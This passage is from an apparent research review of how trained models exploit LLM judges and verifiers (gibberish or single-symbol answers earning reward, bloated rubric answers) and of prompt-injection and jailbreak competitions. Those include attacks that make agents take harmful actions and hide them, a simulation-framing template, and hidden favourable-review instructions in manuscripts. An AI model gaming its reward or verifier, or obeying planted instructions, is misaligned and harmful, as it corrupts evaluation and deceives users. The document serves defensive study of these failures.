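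A more capable judge should make fewer errors, so training has fewer to amplify. But even a rare error can become common once the model being trained starts to earn rewards from it.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's preferences, and optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

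The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In one example, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and which had a true reward of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 but which had a true reward of −0.34.

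Single questions are noisy, but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, the true reward is

R = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gains. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The true reward falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones.

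Larger reward models had a smaller β. The table shows the effect of a smaller β, using made-up values with α fixed at 1. The number of answers best-of-n needs to reach the peak is calculated from its KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n.

| β | d at the peak | Answers needed (n) | True reward at the peak | True reward at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
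| 0.125 | 4 | about 24 million | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Halving β doubles the highest true reward and the distance at which it occurs. At d = 4, the reward model with the largest β has lost all its gains, while the one with half that β is at its peak. In practice, α also changed with reward model size in best-of-n, so the real benefit doesn't depend on β alone.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward R with the formula R = d(α − β log d), and α was nearly the same for every reward model. R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the peak reward from 1.36 to 1.79. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

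Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. More training data made reward models more robust, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this.

Policy size mattered much less than reward model size. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. However, Gao and colleagues thought these GPT-3 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the laws might not hold for policies that could.

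### A weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using LLM judges on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and separately with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers, but its grades didn't affect the training.

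Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
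| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the model lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after step 200, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. A developer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop training. With the strong judge, the model improved until about step 350 and then stayed nearly level.

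Part of the rise in rejected credits could occur because a model that has stopped improving earns few new genuine credits, so the share of wrong ones grows even if their number doesn't. The drop in HealthBench scores is better evidence that training against the weak judge eventually made the model worse.

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but fewer of them. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to content the answer never stated, and 29% to claims that were merely close to the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, in nearly the same proportions.

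Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge in medicine. The panel gave the larger policies' answers higher grades, but for all three sizes, the share of new credits it rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Like Gao and colleagues' result, this suggests that a larger policy doesn't exploit a given judge faster, though all of these policies are weak by current standards.

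A better judge couldn't make up for a flawed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. When using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on checking facts or leaving things out. Capability still helped, since overall quality fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 with the weak one.

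Although each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, the difference in results between the two judges is large and appears in both subjects, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges differ in training as well as capability.

### A more accurate judge that failed

Greater accuracy doesn't always protect a judge from manipulation during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a two-stage check. A program first used fixed rules to compare each answer with the reference, and an LLM judge then reconsidered the answers the program had rejected. This helps because fixed rules often reject correct answers in a different format, such as an angle in degrees when the reference is in radians.

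The two judges were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the same model fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Among the answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

After about 450 training steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the model being trained fell, because that model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The original judge's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

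Tests with prepared attacks predicted this poorly. Huang and colleagues gave both judges 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The original judge accepted 23.6% of answers made up only of symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. The original judge therefore looked easy to exploit, and the fine-tuned judge looked safer on gibberish, one of the two patterns that later fooled it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model in training was too weak to exploit the original judge's errors.

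The prompts may also have contributed. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the maths question, while the original judge's prompt included only the reference and submitted answers. Zhao and colleagues found that judges accepted far more empty answers when the prompt included the question.

Huang and colleagues' tests on other judges show that size alone is a poor predictor of how easily a judge is fooled. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, but the maths version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did best. One of these, the half-billion-parameter xVerify, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. A 3-billion-parameter version kept giving accurate rewards through a full training run.

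### Exposure

A judge's error can spread only if the model in training triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), this leads to a measure called exposure, the number of rewarded responses that a pattern would earn per training step at the start of training:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments). The propensity p is the share of the starting model's responses that fit the pattern, and the FPR is the judge's false positive rate on that pattern. The table shows this calculation for two patterns in one of the runs.

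| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Claim that the answer can be proved, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepted the second pattern more often, but the model wrote the first almost four times as often as the second. The first pattern began to dominate at step 60.

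Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges and looked for 14 known patterns. On its own, the model wrote them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data at three frequencies and changed which patterns were common from run to run. This varied the model's propensity to write each pattern while the judge's errors stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training.

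Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest FPR in only 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In six more runs with two planted patterns, the one with higher exposure spread first every time. In four runs where a rule blocked one pattern, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first in three, and the one with the highest FPR in none.

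Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the patterns that took off did so after 234 to 804 rewards, so doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs.

A pattern's false positive rate (FPR) matters more later in training. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second more often. The training algorithm compares each response with a group of responses to the same problem. Once most of the group uses the first pattern, only a pattern with a higher FPR can beat the group's average.

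The same comparison explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The algorithm takes eight responses to a problem, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

A response has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and about 0.35 when it is one of seven. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded, so it influences training much more than it would if the judge had accepted most of the responses. A more capable policy should be less prone to this on the same problems because more of its answers are correct, but developers usually give more capable models harder problems.

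### Why prepared attacks can rank judges wrongly

Lyu and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison using the same starting models for both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and an empty opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one. That was the only run in which a pattern's exposure to the original judge exceeded 1.92.

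So the original judge wasn't safe, but most of its errors were on answers that the model rarely wrote. Huang and colleagues' tests mixed many versions of each kind of worthless answer, while a model in training repeats the few versions it happens to write. A judge's false positive rate on one version could differ from its average for that kind by up to 67 percentage points.

When a tester averages a judge's results over prepared attacks, the tester chooses how much each attack counts. In a training run, how much an attack matters depends on how often the model writes it. Suppose judge A accepts one pattern 90% of the time, but the model writes it only once in 10,000 responses. Judge B accepts a different pattern 30% of the time, but the model writes it in 3% of responses. With 256 responses per training step, judge A would accept its pattern an average of 0.02 times per step, and judge B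 would accept its pattern 2.3 times. Judge A looks worse in a prepared test, but the model is more likely to learn to exploit judge B during training.

Ranking judges by how many empty answers they accept therefore can't show which judge would do better in training. Qwen2.5-72B accepted far more empty answers than the 7-billion-parameter version in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the difference would matter only if the policy wrote such answers often enough. Which judge does better could also depend on the policy being trained.

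A low average can also hide a serious loophole. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of Lyu and colleagues' patterns but accepted one of them, a single bracket, on 84.7% of problems. Another recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems.

Prepared tests are still useful. Lyu and colleagues measured how well different scores separated exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR alone scored 0.937, close to exposure's 0.974. If a judge almost never accepts a pattern, the pattern's exposure stays low however often the model writes it. The half-billion-parameter xVerify, for example, accepted almost nothing, and no run exploited it.

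These results come from one small policy trained for 300 steps, with patterns the researchers planted. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. A larger policy trained for longer might find loopholes outside the 14 patterns, and a developer can't calculate the exposure of a loophole that nobody has identified.

### Finding and repairing loopholes

Meta's researchers found such a loophole while building *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use phone apps such as email and calendars. Its verifier compares each action that changes something with a correct sequence of actions. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's ID and uses an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, to check flexible content such as the wording of a message.

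Froger and colleagues trained an agent using an early version of their verifier as the reward. The agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. These messages contained no useful answer, but the verifier's LLM judge accepted them. The problem arose in search tasks, where the verifier checks only one of a successful agent's actions. A separate check on the message's style stopped this behavior.

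The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 examples, compared with 72% for an LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria at once. Dividing the work into narrow checks helped. Replacing Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 lowered agreement slightly, to 96%. But the examples came from ordinary agent runs, so the high agreement is weak evidence of how well the verifier would judge messages that a model learns to write only by training against it.

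Developers can also search for loopholes before training. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* for programs that check an agent's work on a computer, for example by running tests. They first told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the checking code. The models found at least one way to cheat on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

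Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a weaker model could repair the verifiers well enough to resist stronger ones. Their method first moves the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't alter. It then repeats a loop:

1. One copy of the weaker model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If this works, another copy repairs the verifier or restricts which files the agent can submit to it.
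3. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't changed the task, known honest solutions have to pass again, and a fresh agent has to solve the task honestly.
4. The next attack targets the repaired version.

GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then tried to cheat, with three attempts per task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker | Without the verifier's code, before → after | With the verifier's code, before → after |
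|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

After the repairs, success rates on honest work stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels. The weaker model's access to the code was essential. When its attacking copy couldn't read the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts after the repairs when it had access to the code. Without the checks on each repair, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, because some repairs also blocked legitimate solutions.

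A weaker model can therefore partly make up for a capability gap with better information and more attempts. The loop resembles adversarial training, except that it changes the verifier's code instead of a model's weights. Code is easier to repair precisely than an LLM judge's tendency to accept a bracket, so the method may not work as well on judges.

Zeng and colleagues haven't yet used the repaired verifiers in reinforcement learning. They instructed their attackers to cheat, and a model in training normally gets no such instruction, so the success rates probably overstate how often such a model would cheat at first. But the attackers had only three attempts per task, while a model in training may have thousands of chances to find a remaining loophole and be rewarded for using it.

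## Public competitions and comparisons of released models

In a public competition, hundreds of people deliberately look for a model's weaknesses to win prize money, whereas a model in training finds a judge's weaknesses by trial and error. Competitors adapt their attacks to the model's responses, and their attacks are more varied than one research team could easily produce. The organisers hide the models' names so that reputation doesn't affect how much effort people put into attacking each model.

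Because nobody controls how these released models differ, a competition can show that one model is harder to manipulate than another but not why. The two largest competitions tested agents, so their results apply only indirectly to judges.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The competition mentioned earlier, in which 464 people attacked 13 models, was the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The AI security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded (3.2%).

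In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing code or using a website. Participants could add text in one place that an outsider might control, such as a message or a code comment. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and then write a reply that hid the action from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

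Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is rarely true of real attackers. But each attempt was a single message, so they couldn't manipulate an agent over several turns. A better attacker could exceed these success rates, since GPT-Red later found working attacks in far more of the copied scenarios than people had.

Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for scoring only if it looked promising, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The success rate was 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. The published rates for each model use attempts.

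These rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus in 13 of them. Most models faced 130 to 160 people, and models that more people attacked did not have clearly higher rates. But about 50 participants accounted for 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what a few skilled people happened to try.

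### What 13 models can show

The organisers compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The p-value was 0.3, which means a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time if capability and ASR were unrelated.

This result, from 13 models, doesn't show that capability and vulnerability to manipulation are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so more capable models could be much more robust, about the same or somewhat more vulnerable.

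If the true correlation were −0.31, only about one in six competitions with 13 models would produce a statistically significant result. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 80 models. More participants wouldn't solve the problem, because each model contributes one point to the correlation however many people attack it. Even these calculations assume that the models are independent, but three of the 13 are Claude models, two are versions of GPT-5 and two are from Amazon's Nova family.

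Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. Among the Claude models, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. But an attack counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and, usually, also hid it in its reply. The organisers also report how often harmful actions led to a full success, which gives a rough estimate of how often each model took the harmful action, whether or not it hid it.

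| Model | Full success, share of attempts | Harmful actions that became full successes | Harmful action, share of attempts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% | about 16% |

Attacks fully succeeded about 60% less often against Opus than against Haiku, but Opus took the harmful action only about a third less often. Much of Opus's advantage came from replies that didn't meet the attacker's other requirements, such as hiding what had happened. That part of the advantage matters less for a judge, because an author who wants a higher mark only needs the judge to give the wrong verdict.

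Thinking was also on for Haiku and off for the other two Claude models. If thinking makes a model more robust, Haiku would have done worse without it and the trend would be steeper.

The organisers argue that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond but had ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Kimi K2 can't read images, so it skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Gemini did worst in those scenarios, with an ASR of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used other tools. Without the screenshot scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest ASR of any model, but by a much smaller margin.

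### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

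Attacks developed on a weak open model may therefore fail against a strong one, while attacks that beat the strong one will probably work on many other models. A fair comparison of several judges on one fixed set of attacks should include some that beat the most robust judge.

The rates, which range from 44% to 81%, are each based on 44 attacks and have a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, so some of the attacks that succeeded against Opus may have begun as attacks on other models.

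Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. One template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Success rates for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates like this. A single participant contributed every version of the simulation template, so some models might have looked more robust if that person hadn't entered.

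The reruns also included Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition. The attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the gap comes from the choice of attacks, since 344 were selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for beating Gemini 3 Pro. But those 344 are only 13% of the set, too few to explain the whole 29-point gap.

### Thinking in released models

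In the same reruns, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% against Kimi K2 without thinking. The true difference may be larger, because the set included 211 attacks that had already beaten the thinking version, which should have made that version look worse. However, Moonshot gave the thinking version additional training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning time as well as the experiments that vary it within one model.

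Other models don't follow a consistent pattern. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) tested four models on 224 harmful prompts in Korean, with thinking off and on.

| Model | ASR, thinking off | ASR, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

Turning on thinking nearly tripled the attack success rate for A.X K2 and cut it by more than a third for GLM-5.1. Both changes are too large to be due to chance. The prompts were jailbreaks, whereas the Kimi K2 result concerns prompt injection. Longer reasoning also did little against jailbreaks in OpenAI's experiments with o1. Someone choosing a judge would have to test the specific model they plan to use, with thinking on and off.

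### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had run a larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it directly or by planting text in data that it read. Planted text had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

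About 3% of attempts succeeded in both competitions, but models may still have improved in between. The Arena usually required participants to hide the attack, used different scenarios and allowed only planted text. The averages of 27.1% and 5.7% are success rates per user session, so they aren't comparable with the Arena's rates either.

Zou and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust. Two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to o3-mini's robustness.

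They then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks made models break their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attempts the rate rose close to 100% for most models. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. For example, an exam candidate who submits one essay gets only one attempt at manipulating an AI judge, unless they can query the same judge privately beforehand.

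### INFUSE

Researchers can compare more models by using prepared attacks. In the INFUSE benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks and planted one of 56 attacks in the files, settings or program output that the agent would read. Every agent used the same simple software, with a single tool for running commands. An LLM judge decided whether the attack had influenced the agent's actions, and automatic checks looked for evidence such as a stolen file.

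Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 was easier to hijack than both the much smaller GPT-5-Nano and the newer GPT-5.4.

| Model | Ordinary tasks passed without an attack | ASR, LLM judge | ASR, automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |

GPT-5-Nano's low ASR may partly reflect incompetence, since it passed only a fifth of the ordinary tasks. Incompetence can't explain the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which passed equal shares of those tasks. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. GPT-5.4 did so less often. Its ASR was lower than GPT-5's by about half according to the LLM judge, but by only a quarter according to the automatic checks.

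Size had no consistent effect in the open models either. The larger Llama and Gemma 3 models had lower ASRs than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5's rose from 20.9% at 14 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion. Across models, the correlation between ASR and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, close to the Arena's −0.31. The plot omits three of the 19 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With 16 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to +0.25, so this result doesn't establish whether ASR rises or falls with capability either.

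Two studies that find a similar weak correlation are somewhat better evidence than one. But they include many of the same model families, and both would show a negative correlation if developers simply gave their most capable models more safety training.

Some of INFUSE's figures are misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, according to the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit had cut Sonnet's runs short. They also compared the judge's verdicts with people's and found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

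The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked and replayed them on the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 22% worked again, though some of this drop would have happened with the original software, because an attack that succeeds once often fails when repeated. On a set of especially effective attacks, adding a warning to the prompt not to follow planted instructions cut the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%.

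Capability can look much more protective in a comparison that mixes old and new models than it does in INFUSE. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections on models that generate compliance documents. The attacks succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. This ranking fits the models' presumed capabilities, but it also fits how much training against injections they probably received. The figure for Sonnet 5 is an average across several kinds of attack. Four kinds succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other kind must have succeeded much more often.

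### Effort or intelligence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also measured robustness by how long its own experts take to break a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes the institute's search for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across the many requests someone would need to carry out a harmful process. The team took about ten minutes to break one model, using an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. By the time of the talk, the team had broken every model it had tested.

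Davies attributes this mainly to effort by developers, such as extra training and separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. He compares the 40-fold increase with results from the competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which more capable models were only slightly more robust. The 40-fold increase is in the time experts needed to jailbreak a whole product, including its classifiers, whereas the competition measured how often people succeeded in attacking agents.

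Better evidence for his view comes from attacks on a single model. Breaking its safeguards took about five hours for requests about biological misuse, which its developer had worked hard to prevent, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's overall capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The improvement could still depend on capability, since Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training.

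Developers have an obvious reason to train models to refuse help with biological weapons, and much less reason to train them to resist flattery in a student's essay. A judge built on a model that takes experts hours to jailbreak could therefore still be easy to manipulate.

Davies calls the time measure rough, and it depends on who is attacking. His team developed more sophisticated attacks as defences improved. A model that took seven hours to break might take less time now, so times recorded in different years aren't directly comparable.

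### Figures for newer models

Newer models do much better against attacks saved from the competitions. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with 1,810 attacks from the Arena's 2026 rounds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra figure is for a version with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

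Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the Arena was also 8.5%, but that was the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the organisers had asked developers to turn off extra safeguards. Astra's rate for a single attempt could be as low as 0.6%, if every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, or as high as 8.5%, if the attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest. The saved attacks had also all beaten at least one model before, while most of those in the live contest failed.

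The table groups the published figures with the results they can reasonably be compared with.

| Test | What the rate counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Live Arena | Successful attempts by people | Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 0.5% |
| Saved Arena attacks, 2026 rounds | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%, GPT-6 Astra 8.5% |
| OpenAI's own indirect injections | Failures per attack | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Astra 0.21% |
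| Benchmark from the 2025 competition | Success on a single attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 about 18%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 14%, Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% |

OpenAI's own test is the weakest evidence of the four, because it uses GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI trains its models against. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a later result for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 series, which means it failed 2.87% of the time. If the test hadn't changed, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra, so models from the same generation can differ greatly.

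OpenAI's jailbreak results need similar care. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. According to the system card, attackers designed the fixed jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so an older model would be expected to score low on them. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes Astra's high scores more convincing.

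*Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes Claude Mythos Preview's results on the benchmark from the 2025 competition. The ASR against Mythos Preview stayed close to zero even after 100 attempts, whereas ten had been enough to break most models in 2025. This is a large improvement against known attacks, but developers had had time to prepare for them. In the same test, Opus 4.6 was slightly more vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6, the reverse of the 4.5 versions' order in the Arena, so a trend within one model family can change between releases or tests.

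Later Claude models kept improving on Gray Swan's tests but not on every test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but that its scores on coding and computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 then became Anthropic's most robust model on that benchmark. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking prompt injections, and treats this as part of a wider pattern of safety regressions.

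These results go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November, less than three months after Astra's, and a new model's robustness can't be inferred from its predecessor's score. Developers also choose which results to publish and which older models to include, so their figures are most useful for deciding which models to test independently.

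## Manipulation attempts on evaluators in use

The best-documented attempts to manipulate AI evaluators outside the laboratory come from scientific peer review, where some reviewers now give the papers they are meant to score to a chatbot. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools for peer review, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide an instruction in the paper that a chatbot will read but a person won't see.

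### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 arXiv preprints contained hidden instructions to review them favourably. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and that most of the papers were in computer science. *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (Price, 2025) quotes a Japan Times report that named Waseda University in Tokyo. The authors had used white text or a tiny font. Ten days after Nikkei's report, Nature said it had independently found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The two lists may overlap.

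The idea may have come from a social media post in November 2024 by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, about harsh reviews from LLMs. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* also traces it to a research paper from the following month, and says both were meant to expose the weakness, not to cheat. Some commentators defended the practice as self-defence against reviewers who use chatbots.

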